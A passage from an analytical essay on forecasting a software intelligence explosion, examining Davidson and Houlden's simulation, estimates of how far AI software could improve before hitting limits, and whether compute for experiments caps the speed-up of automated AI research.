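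| 26 | 0.49 | 12 months | 6.5 months |
| 30 | 0.38 | 20 months | 7.1 months |
| 40 | 0.11 | 130 years | 8.3 months |
| 44 | 0 | never, in practice | 8.6 months |

The two cases are almost identical for nearly three months. After that, the company with constant returns keeps accelerating and reaches the ceiling before the end of the year, by which point each doubling takes two and a half days. With falling returns, software is only about halfway to the ceiling by then, measured in doublings, and the last doubling would take about 600,000 years. Even a forecaster who knew the ceiling exactly would not know whether to expect 26 doublings in the first year, as with falling returns, or 44, as with constant returns.

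The height of the ceiling is less clear than the count of 44 suggests. Ten years of overall progress in one year requires 20 years of software progress, or 80 doublings. At four doublings a year, even the most distant ceiling, 16 years away, allows only 64. On these figures no run could make ten years of progress in one, but Davidson and Houlden find that 18% do. The four yearly doublings are probably of effective compute, and each equals two doublings of software in the simulation's units, because training efficiency doubles every 6 months and software every 3.

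On that reading the median ceiling is 88 doublings away. Acceleration still ends a sixth of the way there, when r falls below 1 after about 15 doublings. The pace peaks at a third above its starting level, and the first year contains about 35 doublings, or 4.4 years of overall progress. Whether r falls steadily or stays constant matters even more here than with the nearer ceiling. With a constant r, software would reach the ceiling in ten and a half months, having made 11 years of progress. If r falls steadily, doubling the distance to the ceiling adds about nine doublings to the first year, while holding r constant at the greater distance adds more than 50.

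### What the simulations show

Davidson and Houlden report how often the model packs a given amount of overall progress into a given time. They add a variant in which automation arrives gradually:

| Outcome | Sudden automation | Gradual automation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more years of progress within 1 year | 57% | 59% |
| 3 or more years within 4 months | 41% | 48% |
| 10 or more years within 1 year | 18% | 32% |
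| 10 or more years within 4 months | 12% | 24% |

They advise taking at most one significant figure seriously. Most of the runs that achieve three years of progress in one year also achieve it in four months, which is informative even at that level of precision. Outcomes vary widely, and many runs are very different from the median case.

Much of the spread comes from r. With everything else at its median and the ceiling 44 doublings away, software reaches the ceiling in about three and a half months if r starts at 3.6. If r starts at 0.5, software goes through only nine doublings in the first year, or a little over one year's worth of ordinary progress. The initial speed-up matters too. Raising it from 2 to 32 increases the first year's total from about 9 doublings to 34.

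The low case matters because r would be about 0.5 if the correction for growing compute were as large as Ho and Whitfill's. An AI company could then automate all of its research and get an eightfold jump in the speed of software progress, yet advance about as far over the next year as in a normal year before automation, when its supply of chips was growing. The 57% probability therefore depends on the judgement that most of the correction is unnecessary.

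In the more typical runs, the limits take hold well after AI has overtaken human researchers, partly because the simulation starts with AI that already matches them. To illustrate the scale of progress, Davidson and Houlden note that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, came three years after GPT-2, and that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came three years after GPT-3.5. They also cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt on what six years of progress, or a millionfold increase in effective compute, would bring. By his estimate, a company that began with 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, thinking 30 times as fast as people, would end with 30 million thinking 120 times as fast. Each would be ahead of the best human expert by about three times the gap between the best expert and a median one.

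Other forecasters expect much more or much less. Davidson and Houlden give roughly a 20% chance to an explosion faster than the median forecast in *AI 2027*. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that an explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

Davidson and Houlden also conclude that, unless the paradigm changes significantly, progress averaged over a year won't be 30 times faster than it has been. In their accounting, that would take about 30 orders of magnitude of improvement in efficiency. But they never sample a ceiling more than 16 years of progress away, so no run could have produced 30 years of progress in one year. The simulation therefore adds no support for this conclusion, which depends on their argument about the ceiling.

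### Gradual automation

Automation will probably be gradual, and if weaker systems have already found many of the easy improvements, the main simulation overestimates how much is left to find.

In the gradual variant, AI at first adds 10% to the usual pace of software progress. The boost grows over five years, during which computing power doubles 12 times, until it reaches the same maximum of between 2 and 32. Because the variant starts earlier, Davidson and Houlden use a higher r, with a median of 1.7 and a range from 0.57 to 5.1. They also move the ceiling three years of progress further away, to a median of 14 years.

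When automation is gradual, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 18% to 32%. Davidson and Houlden attribute this to the more aggressive inputs, and Davidson has since said that with unchanged inputs the gradual version would be slower.

The two sets of inputs don't quite match, which may explain some of the difference. In the variant, r starts at 1.7 with 14 years of progress left before the ceiling, so it has fallen to 1.34 after three years' worth of progress. The main simulation also starts 11 years from the ceiling, but with an r of 1.2. Its r is lower because the last adjustment assumed that software today is about 10 orders of magnitude from its ceiling, rather than 14. With the longer distance, r would fall more slowly and the main results would be somewhat more dramatic.

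Davidson and Houlden consider the variant consistent with their overall conclusion, since a 32% chance is still less than even. But for anyone preparing for the extreme case, a chance of one in three is quite different from one in five.

### Guesses in a simulation

Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It treats AI capability as a single number and does not describe how AI would improve software, for example by generating training data or inventing new algorithms. It also assumes smooth trends. A new paradigm could produce far more progress than the model allows, and the current one could stall shortly after full automation, so both extremes are more likely than the simulation estimates.

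The assumption that each doubling of effective compute will add as much capability as past doublings did could also be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Companies may have to spend a lot of compute producing high-quality data, which they didn't need to do when they could train on text from the internet. But AI researchers may find designs that improve faster with scale than today's do.

When the paper came out, one critic objected that its formality was out of proportion to its evidence. The paper is 40 pages long and includes a Monte Carlo simulation, but many of the inputs are guesses. For example, its estimate of the distance to the ceiling includes a factor of 3 to 30 for fundamental improvements on the brain's learning algorithm, and the critic asked why the factor shouldn't be 300, or 3 million. Much of the case for the initial speed-up comes from asking five people. The critic worried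 that readers who don't study the paper for hours will take its percentages for much stronger evidence than they are.

Davidson replied that the model itself is four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it approaches each input from several angles. With so few inputs, there are no complicated interactions that could hide an error. Running the simulation shows what the guesses imply, and other people can enter their own guesses. Davidson thought that leaving the simulation out would have made the predictions worse and the reasoning harder to check. But Davidson agreed that the ceiling was especially uncertain, that the sampled range was too narrow, and that very large explosions should therefore be given more probability. The published version includes stronger warnings.

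The defence is convincing for the arithmetic, since anyone can work through the median case with a calculator and see how each input affects the result. The percentages are harder to defend. The 57% figure is the share of sampled combinations that pass a threshold, so it is a sensible probability only if the input ranges are sensible.

Davidson tested one of those ranges after another reader pointed out an error in the sum of possible improvements on the brain. Raising the upper limit on the ceiling by six orders of magnitude barely changed the chance of three years of progress in one year. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, and the chance of more than 15 years of progress in four months rose from almost nothing to about 10%.

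## How far software could improve before it reaches its limits

In the simulation, Davidson and Houlden place the software ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI that fully automates AI research. A ceiling must exist because, as Eth and Davidson point out, a fixed stock of chips can run only a finite number of distinct algorithms. But that number is so large that the argument doesn't help locate the ceiling.

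To judge how far software could improve, Davidson and Houlden use the human brain as a reference point. They estimate how much more efficiently people learn than the first automated researchers will, and then how much more efficiently software could learn than people do.

### From the first automated researchers to the brain

Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. Over the 30 years (about 10⁹ seconds) a person takes to become an expert, that comes to about 10²⁴ operations. They assume that a company will use 10²⁸ operations to train the first AI that can fully automate research. If this AI is as good as a human expert, its training is 10,000 times less efficient than human learning, a gap of four OOMs. They widen this estimate to a range of two to six OOMs because both numbers are uncertain.

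The calculation also assumes that an operation is equally useful on a chip and in a brain. Davidson and Houlden chose this assumption to fit their definition of full automation. If the company has enough chips for 10²¹ operations a second, it would complete the training run in about four months. The same chips could then run the equivalent of a million people, about the size of the workforce at the start of the simulation. The assumption therefore keeps the numbers consistent, but it isn't evidence about what AI will be like.

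A range of two to six OOMs is narrow for the uncertainties it has to cover. The gap is six OOMs if the brain does 10¹³ operations a second and two if it does 10¹⁷. The range therefore allows for a hundredfold error in either direction in the estimate for the brain, but no additional error in the estimate for the AI.

Evolution has prepared the human brain, so people don't learn from scratch, but it can't have stored most of an expert's knowledge in the genome. The genome holds only about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, while the brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses. Evolution may have stored a very good learning algorithm there, which AI researchers would still have to find.

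This part of the estimate has the advantage that brains, which are physical systems, already learn this efficiently, whatever the right number is. It's less certain that software on AI chips could do the same, since evolution developed the brain's hardware and algorithms together, while a software-only loop has to use existing chips.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (March 2025) started from a gap of five orders of magnitude. It assumed that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so GPT-6 would use 10²⁹ operations in training. It then added 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

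The figure for GPT-6 was probably too high. According to Davidson and Houlden, Epoch expected the biggest AI company to be able to do a training run of about 10²⁹ operations by the end of the decade, but OpenAI was already offering GPT-6 models in 2026. There seems to be no public estimate of how much computing power OpenAI used. The midpoint falls to 11 OOMs, the same as in the simulation, if OpenAI used 10²⁸ operations, and to 10 if it used 10²⁷.

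The room for software improvement depends on the training compute of the first AI that can fully automate research, whether or not that AI is a version of GPT-6. The less compute it needs, the less room remains, because its developers will already have found some of the possible improvements.

### Gains beyond the brain

Davidson and Houlden list seven ways in which software might learn more efficiently than people do:

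| Source of improvement | Gain | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More data | 10 to 100,000 times | People don't live long enough to make full use of a brain this large |
| More relevant data | 3 to 10 times | Experts spend only a small part of their lives studying their field |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times | AI could write much clearer teaching material and demonstrate superhuman work |
| Freedom from biological constraints | 3 to 100 times | Signals in the brain are slow, and each synapse adjusts only to nearby activity |
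| Building on human variation | 3 to 10 times | Combining what makes some people more able could produce much higher intelligence |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times | Evolution searches blindly, and the genome limits how complicated its algorithm can be |
| Better coordination | 3 to 10 times | AI copies could share their internal states instead of using language |

Multiplying the low ends gives a gain of about 7,000, and multiplying the high ends gives about 90 trillion, a range of 4 to 14 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Davidson and Houlden thought that 14 seemed extremely high and that they might have counted some gains twice, so they lowered the top of the range to 10. Adding the two to six OOMs between AI and the brain gives a total of 6 to 16.

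The largest item is more data. The estimate uses a finding from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper, that developers get the most from a training budget by using about 20 tokens of text for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model). By that ratio, if synapses count as parameters, a brain needs 2 × 10¹⁵ data points. At one data point a second, it gets 10⁹ in thirty years, about two million times fewer than it needs. According to a calculation in Davidson and Houlden's appendix, a much smaller model trained on more data could do equally well with 4.5 OOMs less computing power.

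This calculation applies a rule for language models to the brain, and Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain's best ratio might be completely different. Counting one data point a second is also crude, because a second of sight and sound could contain far more information than a word of text.

Most of the other ranges are educated guesses. A rough calculation supports the range for human variation: if doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning adds about 30 IQ points, then a 100-point gain is equivalent to about 10 times as much computation. For biological constraints, Davidson and Houlden note that chips also have constraints, such as how quickly they can get data from memory.

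The table may count some gains twice. A good curriculum is more relevant and better presented, and it also reduces how much data a student needs. Differences between people presumably come partly from differences in how their brains learn, and the table has a separate row for better learning algorithms. Coordination arguably doesn't belong in the table, because it makes a team of trained AIs more productive but doesn't make training more efficient.

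Cutting the top of the range from 14 to 10 OOMs is a judgement rather than a calculation. Even without double counting, the total would reach 14 only if every gain came out at its estimated maximum. If the seven gains are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the total centres on 9 OOMs, with a 90% chance of being between about 6.5 and 11. The range of 4 to 10 has a midpoint of 7, so the allowance for double counting lowers the middle of the estimate by about two OOMs.

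### More from the same chips, or the same from fewer

Improving training efficiency by ten orders of magnitude could mean that a company can train an equally capable AI with ten billion times less computing power. It could also mean that the company can use the same computing power to train an AI that would have required ten billion times more with the old methods. These describe the same progress on a smooth historical trend, but they can be very different as software approaches its limits.

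The first reading soon implies something impossible. Human learning takes 10²⁴ operations, so a ten-OOM improvement would reduce it to 10¹⁴, which the brain performs in a tenth of a second. No algorithm could produce an expert with so little computation. Davidson and Houlden make the same point about training a human-level AI with the computing power of a single pass through GPT-4. They think the limit in this direction could be much nearer, and they intend their range to have the second reading.

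But the 4.5 OOMs for more data measure a saving in the first sense, the same performance with less computing power, and may not translate into an equal gain at a fixed budget. The second reading also depends on capability continuing to rise with effective compute. At the middle of the range, the best possible software would do with 10²⁸ operations what the software of the first automated researchers would do with 10³⁹. Nobody has trained a model within many orders of magnitude of 10³⁹ operations, so nobody knows whether the historical relationship would hold.

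The ways of adding research labour to the feedback loop may therefore run out at different times. Running more copies of an equally capable AI requires getting the same capability from less compute, which has the nearer limit. After that limit, the loop would depend entirely on making each copy smarter. Most of the forecast would then depend on converting gains in capability into an equivalent number of extra copies, which is already one of the weakest steps in estimating r.

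### Is the range too wide or too narrow?

The best reason to doubt such a high ceiling is that these gains are much larger than any achieved in AI so far. The largest gain Davidson and Houlden cite is in training efficiency for GPT-2, which Epoch estimates rose by two orders of magnitude (OOMs) in three years. Training efficiency has been growing by about half an OOM a year, so 6 to 16 OOMs would take 12 to 32 years at that rate.

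Other readers complained that the range was too narrow. The critic who objected to the simulation's formality also asked why better data should be worth at most a factor of 300, since nothing in the paper rules out a much larger gain. Davidson replied that people with relevant expertise had guessed the values and others had reviewed their guesses. Davidson added the row for better learning algorithms as a catch-all after a reviewer pointed out that further fundamental improvements were possible. Leaving it out would have biased the estimate downward.

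Davidson agreed that the range should be wider, but did not accept that the paper contained no evidence about the size of an explosion. Ten orders of magnitude is more than many technologies have gained in their entire history, and is comparable to the total gain in computing hardware. Returns could easily fall below 1 before software improves that much, even if the ceiling is much higher. This is a good reason not to expect an enormous explosion, but it concerns diminishing returns and doesn't show where the ceiling is.

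Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think a software explosion would end long before software neared its limits. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that AI research needs data from experiments as well as thinking, and that more of one can't easily make up for a shortage of the other. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If it is 1 or higher, a company can keep speeding up research by adding AI researchers, even with no new chips, but if it is below 1, additional researchers eventually contribute almost nothing.

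Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate of the elasticity between labour and capital in AI research, so they look at American manufacturing, where it is about 0.7. They write that at that value the acceleration would end before software had improved even tenfold. They also note that, of the software fields they compare, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They add that tools that automate programming have so far brought only modest gains in research. They accept that all of this evidence is weak, and that the elasticity in AI research could be 1 or higher.

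This objection is compatible with any ceiling. Epoch AI's article says that AI will eventually outperform people at nearly all economically valuable activities. The disagreement is about whether software alone can get there quickly. Davidson and Houlden expect an explosion to last for at least several OOMs, but their model sets the elasticity at exactly 1, so it can't produce the early stop that Erdil and Barnett predict. If the elasticity is as low as in manufacturing, the loop would stall near its starting point until someone built more chips, so it would hardly matter whether the ceiling is 6 or 16 OOMs away.

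### A provable floor: matrix multiplication

The estimates so far treat software as one quantity with one ceiling. For a particular task, computer scientists can sometimes prove that no algorithm could finish in fewer than a certain number of steps. In November 2026, OpenAI published such a proof for multiplying matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). This is especially relevant here because matrix multiplication makes up most of AI's computing, as Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures*.

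The ordinary method for multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes n³ multiplications, because the answer has n² entries and each takes n multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a faster method. It divides each matrix into four blocks and needs only seven block multiplications instead of the usual eight. Applying the method again to each block multiplication, and repeating this on smaller and smaller blocks, reduces the total to about n^2.81.

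Methods for multiplying two n × n matrices take a number of steps that grows as a power of n, and the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power they can get arbitrarily close to. The product has n² entries, so ω can't be below 2. Alman and Li (2026), writing before the new results, noted that this was the only known lower bound and that many people conjectured ω to be exactly 2.

Decades of work brought the best upper bound down to 2.3713 in 2025 and 2.3712 in 2026. OpenAI then lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, in early October. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) reproved this bound with an explicit algorithm. Like Strassen's, the algorithm multiplies a fixed number of blocks with fewer products and then repeats this step.

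On 24 November, OpenAI proved that no method of multiplying matrices can have an exponent below 9/4, with a version of the theorem for the proof checker Lean. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines the argument. One could use a faster algorithm to keep shrinking certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, until the networks were smaller than a separate theorem allows, so no such algorithm can exist. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, found the existence of a proof more shocking than the value, having never expected a lower bound above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

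The exponent in n^2.25 describes only how the number of operations grows with n. The actual number is n^2.25 multiplied by a constant, and Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", meaning that this constant is enormous. For n = 10,000, a large but realistic size, n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion, so ignoring the constant would suggest a thousandfold reduction, or three OOMs of software progress. If the constant is above 1,000, however, the new method is slower than the ordinary one at that size. If it were a million, the new method would be faster only for matrices with more than 100 million rows, and storing one of those would take 10,000 terabytes even at one byte per entry.

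The theorem's lower bound has an explicit constant. According to Maier, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For n = 10,000, that minimum is 500 million, so the ordinary method uses at most 2,000 times the minimum. No software, however intelligent its author, can therefore reduce the number of multiplications for this operation at this size by more than about 3.3 OOMs.

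At this size the discovery hardly changes what was already known. An older theorem by Markus Bläser gave a minimum of about 2.5n², or 250 million multiplications, which is half the new minimum. For matrices with fewer than about 600 rows, the older minimum is higher. Above that size the new one is higher, but its advantage grows only gradually as matrices get larger.

This floor also doesn't establish a limit on how far AI can improve. The theorem covers the exact product of two arbitrary matrices, while a neural network can often tolerate approximate answers. More importantly, software can improve by needing fewer or smaller multiplications. The 4.5 OOMs in the Chinchilla calculation come entirely from training a smaller model on more data, not from faster matrix multiplication. The floor would limit AI as a whole only if intelligence couldn't be achieved with less matrix multiplication,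 and nobody has proved anything like that.

Estimating a ceiling from trends can be misleading, because progress may slow when people run out of ideas of a certain kind, long before they reach what is possible. In the summer of 2026, the upper bound on ω had fallen by less than 0.001 in a year, but within months AI had lowered it by 0.12.

Aaronson describes a similar result for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method dates from the 1960s and takes about N log N steps for N data points. OpenAI found one that takes about N times the square root of log N, and proved that this is essentially the best possible for that type of algorithm. For a million points, the improvement is at most about 4.5-fold, ignoring constant factors, so the standard method was already within one OOM of the limit.

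### Problems that resist more computing power

Some problems are so hard that even a very high software ceiling makes little difference. Suppose the compute needed to solve a problem doubles with each added element, such as another city on a delivery route. Twelve OOMs of additional effective compute, the middle of Forethought's range, would then allow only 40 more elements. An AI that could plan a route through 60 cities could handle 100 after becoming a trillion times more efficient.

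Mathematicians have struggled to prove that important problems really are this hard. One recent success is VP ≠ VNP, for which OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs in November 2026. It implies that the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the permanent, a function of a matrix, grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size. The more famous P versus NP question is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most researchers think the answer is no. The question remained open in late November, though Aaronson now feels that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

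Such a proof would probably matter less to AI progress than one might expect. These theorems are about exact solutions and the hardest cases, but in practice people often need only a good answer to a typical case. Boolean satisfiability, a standard example, has no efficient general solution if P ≠ NP, yet research on programs for solving it has had high returns, with an r above 1 in Epoch's data. People don't solve the hardest cases either, so these limits don't suggest that AI would stop near the human level.

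Chaotic systems like the weather pose a different difficulty, because small errors in the initial measurements grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, measuring everything a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only 20 days. Better software can make full use of the measurements, but it can't recover information that nobody collected. An AI forecaster could be far ahead of people at first and still stop improving soon afterwards.

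### Skills with no training signal

AI might also fail to learn a skill because it has no way to practise. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating AI research won't quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything, because the necessary data doesn't exist for most tasks. The internet contains a lot of code, which is what programming produces, but its material on running a company or negotiating with an armed group is mostly descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

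Greater learning efficiency doesn't solve this problem, because an AI without data has nothing to learn from. In the derivation of the ceiling, the three rows about data supply two of the four OOMs of gains beyond the brain at the low end, and about 8.5 of the 14 at the high end. These gains depend on AI being able to obtain or create the data it needs, which is much more plausible for programming than for politics.

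AI could try to create practice tasks by simulation, but Reed sees two obstacles. First, an AI that doesn't understand a skill can't tell whether its simulation rewards the right thing. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that an automatic grader accepts on the benchmark SWE-bench. Second, some information, such as what customers will want from a future product, doesn't exist until people make real choices.

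The most natural reply is that people learn unfamiliar jobs as they go. Software that learned as efficiently as the brain could do the same, and many copies could pool their experience. Reed answers that researchers in an isolated data centre could not tell which learning algorithm works best without a wide range of real problems to test them on.

That answer depends heavily on the isolation. A company that keeps selling its AI while it automates research would see how the AI performs in many kinds of work and could use the results to choose between learning algorithms. The argument also applies only weakly to the software loop itself, because AI research consists largely of programming and experiments with measurable results. If Reed is right, AI could become far better than people at AI research while improving much more slowly at other work, at a pace set by how quickly businesses adopt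 it and share their data.

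## Whether computing power for experiments caps the speed-up

An AI company that automates its research gains a huge workforce but no extra chips for testing ideas. Researchers usually can't tell whether a new algorithm works until they train a model with it. A larger workforce could plan its experiments better and waste fewer of them. But once the experiments are as informative as possible, extra researchers don't help, and progress slows because each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last. Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), considers this the best objection to a software intelligence explosion.

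Davidson and Houlden's simulation rules out such a stop by assumption. Economists have a more general formula that allows for one.

### A limit on what more researchers can do

The formula is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

Y = (αL^ρ + (1−α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of research, L is labour, K is computing power for experiments and α is the weight of labour. The parameter ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution instead:

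σ = 1/(1−ρ)

If ρ is 0, σ is 1 and the formula becomes L^α · K^(1−α), the simulation's research input. If ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements, meaning each is of little use without the other.

The cap is the level that Y approaches as L grows and K stays fixed. If L, K and Y all equal 1 today and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so Y approaches (1−α)^(1/ρ). With equal weights, this is 2^(−1/ρ). The table also shows the effect of 900 times as much labour, the increase that Davidson and Houlden assume at full automation.

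| ρ | σ | Pace with 900 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.7 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 30 | no cap |

Erdil and Barnett rely on a manufacturing estimate of 0.7 for σ, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. At that value, software progress would speed up by less than a factor of six, however many superintelligent researchers worked on it. Davidson has heard that economists' estimates of ρ for various industries run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speed-up at a factor somewhere between about 2 and 100.

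The cap also depends on the weights. The best data Whitfill knows of is a press report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. If the weights match those spending shares, compute has a weight of 0.59 instead of 0.5, and the cap at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to 14.

A negative ρ can also stop the acceleration long before the pace of research nears its cap. At the start, with equal weights, 1% more labour raises the pace by 0.5%. At ρ = −0.2, after a 900-fold increase in labour, another 1% raises it by only 0.2%. The returns to software research, r, shrink in the same proportion. Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2 would become about 0.5, so the pace of software progress would jump tenfold at full automation and then immediately start to fall. Even at ρ = −0.1, r would be about 0.8.

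In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the general conditions for an explosion with fixed compute. If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β, as in the basic equation. If σ is exactly 1, λ times the weight of labour must exceed β, which is the corrected version of r. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so every discovery makes the next one easier. But then a fixed team of human researchers could have set off an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

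### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research itself. Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. If a company keeps its costs as low as possible, then:

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

If researchers become 10% more expensive relative to chips and a company responds by using about 25% more compute per employee, then σ is about 2.5, and chips are an easy substitute for people. If the company barely changes its compute per employee, σ is close to zero.

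The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. The regressions use 27 company-years, although these periods add up to only 25. Whitfill and Wu put the variables together from several sources:

- **Labour** is total headcount from PitchBook, a business database, which doesn't separate researchers from other staff.
- **Wages** come from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI up to 2018. For the rest, Whitfill and Wu used job postings, salary websites and news reports.
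- **The price of compute** is the rental price of the chips each company was probably using, per unit of calculation.
- **Training compute** is the yearly total of Epoch's estimates for each company's notable models.
- **Research compute** is one third of training compute, for every company and every year, because the news site The Information reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024.

They then estimated σ in two ways. The baseline treats raw computing power as the input to research. The alternative assumes that experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, so the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. This version adds training compute to the regression as a control.

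The table gives the main estimates and the checks, with standard errors in brackets.

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
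| Local wages used to isolate price effects | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The baseline estimate allows an explosion, but the alternative rules one out. (A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.) Both estimates come from the same history. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on chips, as they do when chips can easily replace people. But frontier training runs grew faster than chip prices fell. If a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of a frontier run, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, and companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on them. They would do that only if researchers were a poor replacement for experiments.

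Neither estimate is strong. The frontier-experiment version needs data on how many such experiments companies could run, and the one-third rule makes that number constant by assumption. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Later work also casts doubt on the ratio of experiment compute to training compute, which the rule sets at one to three. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one. An error in the ratio would change the estimate of σ only if the true ratio varied over time.

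The baseline has the better data, but it attributes the growth in compute to prices. Companies also bought chips because they had learned that larger models work better, and they would have bought many of them at any price. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the baseline were correct, controlling for training compute shouldn't change the answer, but doing so changes it completely. They also describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but with different compute prices the baseline σ drops below the threshold of 1, to 0.89. That estimate is too close to 1 to distinguish from it, but taken literally it implies a cap of about 300.

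### Whether small experiments predict large ones

The speed-up therefore depends heavily on how large experiments have to be, which Josephson also considers a crux of the debate in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. If researchers can trust results from runs a thousand times smaller than frontier runs, the same chips allow a thousand times as many useful experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, such a constant advantage doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from runs that are an ever smaller fraction of the frontier size.

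There is some evidence that small experiments could substitute for large ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small models using scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with model size, data and compute. They think more research could plausibly produce better ways to extrapolate. But a scaling law mainly predicts how one design will improve as it grows. To choose between two designs, researchers need to know whether the one that performs better in small runs will still do so in large ones.

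Past progress in algorithms is less encouraging. Cunningham and colleagues report a finding by Gundlach and co-authors that the efficiency of pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) has improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. Over five years, those rates compound to about 8-fold and 100-fold, so researchers who tested the same ideas only on small models would have missed most of their value.

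Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme formula:

C = min(A, T) · T

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise C only until A reaches T. After that, C stays at T² until the company gets more chips, no matter how many researchers it has or how good their ideas are.

They also suggest that the past may be a poor guide, because companies expected to have more compute every year and so had little reason to look for algorithms that make the most of small training runs. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to look for them, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody knows how many such algorithms exist, since the best-funded researchers have hardly looked for them.

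Extra AI labour may also be of little use even when experiments are cheap. METR tested AI agents on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The returns to spending on human labour, which METR put at about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, fell much more slowly. The agents' progress curve comes from a single run, and better AI might not stall at the same point. But because NanoGPT is small, a need for frontier-sized experiments can't explain why these agents stalled.

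### Davidson's case for a high cap

Davidson doubts that estimates from the wider economy apply to AI research. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee. If that were true with compute fixed, the speed-up would already exceed the cap of 5.7 at ρ = −0.4.

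Substitution also tends to be easier over long periods. Charles Jones has suggested this is because businesses need time to invent ways of working that suit a new mix of labour and capital. In a factory that may take decades, but Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. They could also switch to whichever kind of research needs the least compute, such as building better tools around existing models. A shortage of chips would then stop progress only if it blocked every kind of research. However, Whitfill points out that σ might fall over time, in which case an explosion could start and then die out when σ drops below 1.

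Davidson gives more weight to an argument about the caps themselves. With unlimited superintelligent labour, a company could optimise every part of its software and rely on smaller, better-designed experiments. Davidson finds a speed-up of less than 10 times implausible, and one of less than 30 times somewhat implausible. This suggests a ρ between −0.2 and 0. Davidson notes that a washing-machine factory has much less to gain from optimising everything and has no real equivalent of a smaller experiment.

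This reasoning estimates ρ from a guess about the maximum speed-up, which ρ is supposed to predict. A sceptic who thinks the maximum is fivefold can use the same method to get −0.4. Observed speed-ups would be better evidence, because a speed-up achieved with fixed compute rules out every value of ρ that implies a lower cap. Such a speed-up is hard to observe because companies, including Anthropic during its acceleration in 2026, have been adding chips and AI labour at the same time.

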